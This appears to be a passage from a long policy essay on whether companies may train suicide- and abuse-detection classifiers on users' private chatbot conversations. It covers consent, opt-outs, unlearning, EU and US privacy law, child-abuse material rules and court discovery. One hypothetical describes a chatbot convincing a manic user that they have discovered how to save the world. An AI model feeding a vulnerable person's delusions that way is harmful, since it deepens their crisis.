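The case for the exception is strongest when the user is the one doing harm. A man who grooms children would opt out if that kept his messages from the people building a detector, and few would say he deserves the choice. For people in crisis, the case rests on accuracy. The flagged chats include the rare positive examples a developer needs. People who opt out may also express distress differently from those who don't, so a classifier trained without their chats may fail them in particular.

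However, the exception gives people the least control over the most intimate things they write. Someone may have opted out precisely because they meant to talk about suicide, yet the company can still use that conversation, even though it would have respected the opt-out if they had asked for a recipe.

False alarms make this worse. The classifier in the earlier worked example was wrong in nineteen of every twenty flags. Most of the people who lose their opt-out would therefore not be in crisis at all. They would be grieving, or writing a novel, or worried about a friend. (Their chats are useful as negative examples, but that is a reason for the company to want them and not a reason for the users to agree.)

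The exception also improves accuracy less than the accuracy argument suggests, because it adds only conversations that an existing classifier has flagged. It corrects for people who refuse consent, but not for people the classifier can't recognise, who may be more important to reach.

On balance, a single clause covering both kinds of flag is hard to defend. A company could keep the exception for users who exploit others and give people in distress a separate setting. It could also use opted-out users' chats only to count the classifier's errors inside a sealed system, which would show whether the classifier was missing these users without training on their words. Either option needs a classifier that can separate the two groups, and it will sometimes get this wrong. For example, it may mistake someone describing abuse they suffered for someone planning abuse.

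### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line, an American helpline charity, had shared data from texters' conversations with Loris, a company it had helped create and partly owned. Loris sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity argued that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms of service, which it linked to at the start of each conversation.

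Few people accepted that defence. Brendan Carr, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, urged the charity to stop, and within days it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

Crisis Text Line's arrangement with Loris caused outrage without anyone showing that Loris had identified a single texter. People objected to using the conversations to help companies calm down angry customers, so better anonymisation would not have helped much. Crisis Text Line had also used past conversations to move the texters in greatest danger to the front of the queue, and that drew far less criticism. Someone asking for help can see why earlier conversations should help decide who gets an answer first, but has no such reason to help a company with its customer service.

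A safety classifier is much closer to the queue than to Loris. That would change if the company sold the classifier, used the same data to make its chatbot more engaging, or let "safety research" expand to cover most of its work.

The terms of service were weak evidence of agreement in any case. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms that required them to hand over their first-born child. A texter who is thinking about suicide would probably not read more carefully than these students, who were not in crisis.

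### What the Interviewer's participants agreed to

The participants in the 1,250 published interviews about work, conducted with the tool Anthropic Interviewer, had clearly volunteered. After Li traced some of the scientists among them through their publications, she and the company disagreed about what the participants had accepted.

A day after the release, Li asked Anthropic to take the transcripts down, at least temporarily, explain the risk to the participants and ask again for their consent. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts, that its redaction was only a courtesy, and that it had advised anyone who wanted to stay anonymous not to share identifying details. The company clarified the dataset's description of the consent, but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

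If the consent form was as clear as Anthropic's reply, the company has a good argument. People may choose to speak publicly about their work. But it did not publish the full consent process, and the interviewer's script for the general workforce told participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Someone who heard that could easily conclude that the published version would be anonymous. (Li traced scientists, who belonged to a different group and may have heard something else.)

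It was also unreasonable to expect participants to follow the advice to leave out identifying details. The interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, then asked follow-up questions. While answering, participants would have had to realise that a method and a timeline could identify them. The nurse would likewise have to realise that mentioning a boat could identify someone.

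Anthropic's current terms for its studies are more explicit. They allow the company to use responses for training where the law permits, combine them with other account data for aggregated analysis, publish de-identified responses, and share data with selected researchers or journalists. This is a fuller description than most users get, but it bundles uses that a participant might want to judge separately, since someone might be glad to help a researcher but not want a journalist to read the transcript.

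### Asking someone in crisis

A company can ask for permission before, during or after a crisis, and each option has problems. At sign-up, people are calm but have no particular conversation in mind. During the crisis, they may agree because they think the help depends on it. Someone in a manic or psychotic state might agree eagerly because a chatbot has convinced them that they have discovered how to save the world, and they want everyone to read the transcript.

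Asking for consent a few weeks after the conversation seems best. The person can read what they wrote, and the company can explain exactly what it wants to use. But some people will have died, and others will find the request upsetting. An email with the subject "your conversation about self-harm" could reveal the conversation to anyone who shares the inbox, so the request should appear inside the account instead. The company would have to store the text until it asks, so for Anthropic's ordinary chats it would have to ask within 30 days.

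Minors complicate all of these. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults, flags chats in which a user mentions being younger, and closes the account if a review confirms it. Nothing in the wording of the safety exception leaves out those flagged chats, although a child was never supposed to be able to accept the terms. OpenAI accepts users from 13 with a parent's permission. A parent can reasonably decide for a child about most things, but not about a conversation in which the child describes abuse at home. Asking the parent would reveal it. This is where a panel is most useful, particularly one that includes clinicians and young adults who have been through something similar. (Whether any of these permissions is valid in law is a separate question.)

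Most crisis conversations also describe other people. The nurse can agree to share her own thoughts, but Carol and the brother's family had no say. Anthropic's July 2026 policy makes users responsible for having "the necessary rights, permissions, or authority" for what they enter. That makes sense for a contract or a client's file, but a woman can't reasonably be expected to get her violent partner's permission before she describes him to a chatbot. The practical answer is to remove details about other people more strictly than details about the user, although this makes the classifier somewhat less accurate when the danger comes from one of those people.

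### Can anyone withdraw?

If a Claude user turns off the training setting, Anthropic will not use their new or stored chats in future training. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations after a user opts out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*, 2026). Neither company removes a user's data from models it has already trained, and Anthropic says this explicitly.

Removing data from a trained model is called machine unlearning. The only method certain to work is to delete the conversation and retrain the model from scratch. Doing this on request would cost far too much for a large chatbot, but a safety classifier is small. The smallest one in the Sheffield experiments took eight minutes to train. A company could collect withdrawals and retrain every month, so the usual objection about cost is weak for classifiers.

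Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to get the same result with less retraining. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their outputs by vote. When someone withdraws, only one model needs retraining. This works badly for rare harms. If five people in the dataset gave away a pet before an anniversary, 15 or more of the 20 models would not be trained on any such case, and they would outvote the few that had been.

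Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never trained on the text. They are fast, but traces of the text can survive. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods on language models. The models retained about 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. That rose to about 83% after the researchers applied a routine form of compression, storing each parameter in four bits. A developer who tested only the uncompressed model would have thought the method worked fairly well.

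Unlearning, which removes the influence of a user's data from a trained classifier, can draw attention to the user who asked for it. An attacker with copies of the classifier from before and after unlearning can submit that user's message to both, and a large drop in confidence would suggest that the user withdrew consent. Processing many withdrawals together makes this attack harder.

To remove a user's conversation on request, the developer first has to find it. Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's ID before training, which protects the user's identity from engineers but could also prevent the company from finding the chat when the user asks for its removal. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* warns that such requests are complex and that users' rights are limited. However, the older privacy policy allowed the company to re-identify flagged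 material to enforce its rules against the user, and ConductAtlas's automated summary lists the same power in the July 2026 version. If the company can restore the link to enforce its rules, it should also be able to restore it when a user wants to withdraw.

A company cannot withdraw a conversation from classifiers whose weights it has published or from files that a partner has copied. Training with differential privacy reduces this problem because any one conversation has little influence on the classifier when ε is small. The company would still have to delete a withdrawn conversation from the training file.

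### What people accept, and what they might stop saying

The most relevant evidence on attitudes comes from medicine. In a study published in 2020, Elizabeth Ford and colleagues asked a citizens' jury in Britain whether researchers should be able to use the free text in medical records. The eighteen jurors listened to experts and debated for three days. They supported sharing medical data for research, but were more cautious about free text than about coded entries. They preferred that a computer, rather than people, extract information from the notes, and wanted patients to know how their data would be used and have a clear way to opt out.

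Eighteen people can't represent a country, and they were judging research for public benefit, not a company's product. But they had far longer to think than survey respondents do. Their preferences would support automatic labelling and sealed processors, and count against an exception that overrides the opt-out.

The most serious worry is that people will stop confiding if they know their conversations are reused. In 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues tested a similar worry in a randomised trial with 562 American high-school students, who listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. Some heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions, and the rest heard no mention of confidentiality.

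| What the doctor promised | Students willing to see that doctor again |
|---|---|
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |
| Confidentiality with exceptions | 62% |
| Nothing | 53% |

The exceptions lowered the result by ten percentage points, but an honest promise with exceptions still did better than no promise. This suggests that a chatbot company could clearly explain how it reuses conversations without driving most people away. The comparison is loose, since the students were imagining a visit and the exceptions concerned telling other people, which is more alarming than training a model.

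Even a small effect would matter for ChatGPT, where about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If training on the chats of people who had opted out raised a classifier's recall by two percentage points, it would flag about 24,000 more of them. If 2% of the 1.2 million stopped confiding in ChatGPT, that would also be about 24,000 people. A missed flag is the smaller loss, because a flag may lead only to a banner. Someone who gives up on the chatbot might turn to a friend instead, but many have no obvious alternative. Millions of people, many undiagnosed or never in treatment, rely on chatbots as a primary or only source of mental health support, according to Partnership on AI (2026).

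Neither two-point figure is a measurement. Companies could measure how many people fall silent by showing a random group of users one plain sentence about reuse and checking whether they disclose less. At present the effect is probably small, mainly because few users know about the exception. A company that relies on users not knowing takes the same risk Crisis Text Line took, that they will all find out at once.

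## What do privacy and child-protection laws allow?

A permission that meets a company's own terms may still be legally invalid. Suppose a developer selects 2,000 crisis chats from its chatbot's traffic, including the nurse's, to train a classifier that it wants to give to another company. Privacy law generally treats the training and the handover separately, so a justification for training doesn't automatically cover the handover.

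### Why legitimate interest is not enough in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Companies that train AI often rely on "legitimate interest" under Article 6, because it doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains the test for this basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The developer must not have a less intrusive way to pursue it, and the interests of the people whose data is used must not outweigh it.

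Detecting suicidal crises should easily count as a legitimate interest, but it is harder to show that using real conversations is necessary. Regulators will ask whether invented or anonymised ones would be enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft on a related problem, also tells developers to consider synthetic data before they collect personal data. The developer could point out that classifiers trained only on invented text did worse in the comparisons described earlier. That is a decent argument for using some real chats but a weaker one for using all 2,000, because one classifier did better with far fewer real posts when invented text was added.

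Users can also object, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests. A developer that makes a safety exception to opt-outs would probably need such grounds for every EU user who objects.

A developer that passes this test must also comply with Article 9, which bans the use of "special categories" of data, including data about health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets health data broadly. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines counts, even if no prescription is needed, so a message about wanting to die almost certainly does too. The EDPB also cites a 2023 ruling that if data is collected in bulk and nobody can separate the sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection, a single sensitive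 item brings the whole set under the ban.

| Exception in Article 9 | What it requires | Does it cover the 2,000 chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | A specific, informed statement that the person can withdraw | Yes, for users who gave it, but accepting general terms is not enough |
| Vital interests | A threat to someone's life, and a person who can't give consent | It may cover an emergency call, but not training |
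| Data the person made public | A deliberate disclosure to the general public | No |
| Health care | Care under a professional bound by secrecy | Perhaps for a clinic's own tool, but not for a general chatbot |
| Substantial public interest | An EU or national law that provides for the use | Only where such a law exists |
| Scientific research | An EU or national law, with safeguards | Possibly, depending on the country |

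Most developers can realistically rely only on explicit consent or the research exception. The EDPB adopted guidelines on research data in April 2026, according to *EDPB brings clarity to data processing for scientific research* (2026), an announcement from Malta's regulator, the IDPC. A university that studies how to detect crises has a better claim to the research exception than a company that plans to give its classifier to a business partner.

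### When a trained model counts as anonymous

If the finished classifier is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it and the developer can give it to anyone. According to the EDPB, a model isn't always anonymous just because it contains parameters instead of text. The developer must show that there is only an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data from either the model itself or its answers to queries. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The EDPB's opinion lists membership inference as one of the risks.

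The chance must be insignificant "for any data subject", a standard that is hard to meet for a classifier trained on rare cases. Ambiguous conversations leak more than the rest, so an average AUC close to 0.5 would be poor evidence that the nurse's message is safe.

The opinion lists differential privacy among the measures regulators should look for but sets no value of ε, so a developer could truthfully report using it with a guarantee too weak to give much protection. Attack tests also count as evidence of anonymity, but the EDPB warns that passing them shows resistance only to the attacks tested. A model that only the developer's employees can query may need less testing than one that anybody can download, so the planned handover makes anonymity harder to prove.

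If the classifier isn't anonymous, the other company handles personal data as soon as it runs it. Before using the classifier, the company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for instance by asking where the chats came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The check should be more thorough if the company's use carries greater risks.

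Under the opinion, if a developer breaks the law in training but then makes the model truly anonymous, the original violation should not make later use of the model unlawful. Regulators can still act against the developer for the training. This rule would be hard to exploit deliberately, because a developer that can't document how it achieved anonymity fails its duty of accountability. Few could provide convincing documentation for a classifier trained on 2,000 unusual conversations without differential privacy.

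### Sending the chats under a code

Suppose the developer also wants to send the chats to the other company for labelling. The developer replaces each account number with a random code and keeps the key. This is called pseudonymisation, and a 2025 ruling changed the arguments companies can make about it.

The case, EDPS v SRB, began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Some of them complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The press release on the case, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), summarises three findings:

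- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may be anonymous to a recipient that can't reasonably identify the people behind them.
- The duty to inform people depends on what the original organisation knew when it collected the data. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

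The ruling concerned the data-protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. By the same reasoning, the crisis chats remain personal data for the developer, which holds the key, and it has to tell users who will receive them. The company receiving the chats may be outside the GDPR, but only if it can't identify anyone. Replacing the nurse's account number with a code might not prevent it from identifying her, because her message still mentions the boat.

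The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, adopted in July 2026, follow the ruling. The same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, according to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026). The public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026), so the final wording could still change.

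The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, offers a more practical test. A developer should imagine a "motivated intruder" who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more, but does not hack or break in anywhere. If this person would probably fail, the data can count as anonymous.

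The test gets harder to pass as search tools improve. An AI search agent can now do much of the intruder's work cheaply, so a redacted file that passed a few years ago may fail today. The nurse's message would fail even without AI, because one phone call to someone in her town would reveal whose brother was on the boat.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Another would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, as explained in ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*.

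The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data but kept provisions that allow the use of sensitive data in AI training. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that it also kept legitimate interest as a basis for training, with a right to object. The privacy group noyb argues that the text would make almost any AI-related use of personal data lawful, and that its stated safeguards add nothing to existing law (*AI*, 2026).

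None of this is law yet. Parliament was due to settle its own position in February 2027, but its talks have paused because its largest group is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 report by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

Even if the package passes, it may not help this developer much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes the proposed Article 9 exception as covering sensitive data that appears "incidentally". That would include a suicidal message somewhere in a billion scraped web pages, but probably not 2,000 chats that a developer selected because they are about suicide.

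In July 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to a separate package amending the AI Act (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). The package includes a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. That might help a developer check whether a classifier misses people from a particular ethnic group, but it doesn't give developers general permission to train on crisis chats.

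### Health privacy in the United States

HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, applies to health insurers, clearing houses that process health claims, most health-care providers, and companies that handle records on their behalf. If a hospital offers its patients a chatbot, the company that supplies it is therefore covered. Many Americans would expect HIPAA to also protect a conversation about suicide that someone has at home in the same company's app, but it doesn't, even if they type the same words.

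State law fills part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, covers any information that can be linked to a consumer and identifies their physical or mental health. This includes conclusions that an algorithm draws from other data, so a distress score stored with an account number is probably covered. A company needs consent to process such data unless the processing is necessary to provide the service the person asked for, and it needs separate consent to share the data. Selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. People can sue under the state's consumer-protection law.

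Showing the nurse a helpline banner is arguably part of the service she asked for, but training a classifier for another company is much harder to describe that way. The Act doesn't say whether handing over a trained model counts as sharing the data it was trained on, so a careful developer would ask for both consents.

The Act makes an exception for preventing or detecting harassment and malicious or illegal activity, so a company could use a groomer's messages without asking him. Suicidal thoughts are not illegal or malicious, so the exception doesn't obviously cover the nurse. This is similar to the distinction suggested in the last section between people who exploit others and people in distress.

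Removing identifiers can take data outside these laws, but each law defines de-identified data differently (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining de-identification*). Under HIPAA, an organisation can either remove the identifiers the law lists, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone, or have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. California's privacy law requires the company to commit publicly not to re-identify the data and to bind recipients by contract, but it doesn't list identifiers to remove.

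The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies nationwide that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In 2023, the online counselling company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook and others for advertising, despite having promised to keep it private. In other cases, the FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In 2022, Weight Watchers had to delete algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

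Those settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but they show that a developer that trains on users' chats after promising not to could lose the classifier as well as the file. A company that plans to build a product on the classifier should first ask for proof that the developer had permission to use the chats.

Children under 13 have further protection under a federal rule. When the FTC tightened the rule in 2025, it said that a company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's personal information to another company for AI training. If a child's chat describes abuse by a parent, the company may therefore need that parent's consent to share it for training.

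### A duty to detect, without permission to train

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish the details on their websites. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

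From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't contain users' personal information, and operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

The referral count will be easy to misread because most referrals may be false alarms. An operator with a less accurate classifier could appear to have far more users in crisis.

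An operator can hardly comply with SB 243 without some way of detecting suicidal messages, but the law doesn't give it permission to train on them. To train on messages from people in Washington or the EU, the operator still needs their consent or another legal ground. It can meet both obligations with a classifier that is given a written policy, or with one trained on invented conversations and chats from users who gave explicit permission. Counting the classifier's errors on live traffic would be easier to justify than building a permanent training file, because the operator needs the counts to know whether its protocol works.

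### Material that developers may not possess

Criminal law is the first constraint on using images and videos of child sexual abuse, ahead of privacy law. US federal law makes it a crime to possess such material knowingly and has no general exception for research. The UK and many other countries have similar bans. A developer can't collect 2,000 examples, even with good security and intentions. It can't generate them either, because UK law also covers realistic artificial images, and US federal law covers those indistinguishable from pictures of a real child.

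Police and a few specialist organisations can lawfully handle the material. In the United States, the main one is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation works under an agreement with police and prosecutors. US online services that become aware of apparent abuse material must report it to NCMEC and preserve the contents of the report for a year. Since 2024 they may keep them longer to prevent abuse or reduce its spread. That wording might let a service improve its own detector, but it doesn't let it send the files to another developer.

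Developers therefore build classifiers through the authorised bodies. Trained analysts confirm and label the material, the training program runs where the files can lawfully be held, and the developer receives the model or its error rates. Thorn, a US non-profit, trained its classifier partly on data from NCMEC's reporting system. These organisations can also share hashes, which are short codes computed from files that analysts have already confirmed. A service can compare the hashes with uploads without holding the images, but hashes can't detect new material.

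Some researchers use lawful images instead. In Australia, Monash University and the federal police have asked adults to donate ordinary photos of their own childhoods. A model can learn from these photos to recognise children, and other software can check for sexual content. Combining the two checks is less direct than training a model on confirmed abuse images, but every donor can consent.

The US federal possession ban concerns images, and most grooming conversations consist only of words, so a developer could lawfully hold many of them, subject to privacy law. The developer would first need a process for finding and reporting illegal attachments. Canadian and Australian laws also cover some written material, so copying a file between countries may change whether it is legal.

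In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether a model can produce child abuse images. Without such a scheme, a tester who gets a model to produce one may commit an offence. The proposal covers testing generative models under strict conditions, and would not let an ordinary developer assemble a training set.

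### Scanning private messages in Europe

EU law protects the confidentiality of messages between people. In 2021, the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let messaging and email services scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse, including grooming. In 2024, it extended the exemption until 3 April 2026, so scanning after that date needs a further exemption or another legal basis.

The exemption also limited how a service could use what it found. The service could keep suspected content for at most 12 months, and only to report it, block the account, create a hash, handle complaints or respond to the police. These purposes did not include training a better classifier.

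The Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022 that could have forced services to scan. The Council's position of November 2025 dropped the obligation but would let voluntary scanning continue permanently. The Council and Parliament must agree on a text before it becomes law. These scanning rules probably don't cover chatbot companies, since a chat with a machine is not a message between people, but the GDPR still applies to them.

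### When a court asks for the chats

Even a developer that satisfies every privacy regulator may have to give its stored conversations to an opponent in court. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new data ended in September 2025.

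In November 2025, the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges relied on the removal of identifying details and on a court order that restricts who can see the conversations.

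OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If the share of those conversations is no higher, the sample includes about 10,000 of them, five times the number of conversations in the developer's whole training file. None of the people who wrote them were involved in the dispute about newspaper articles. If they had told a psychotherapist the same things, US federal law would usually have kept the conversation out of court, but no such privilege generally covers conversations with a chatbot.

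A labelled training file is easier to demand in a lawsuit than a general archive. A lawyer in a wrongful-death case could ask for every chat the company had marked as suicidal, and the company couldn't object that finding them would take too much work. By then the company couldn't lawfully delete the file, because it must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

The developer has to protect the chats by deleting them routinely, before any dispute begins. It could delete the 2,000 chats once it has trained and tested the classifier, and keep the error counts, the written definition of risk and the records of its privacy tests. But it could then no longer retrain the classifier from scratch when a user withdraws consent. Training with differential privacy makes this limitation easier to accept. Without it, the developer has to set a fixed period for withdrawals, tell users the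 end date, and keep the chats only until then.
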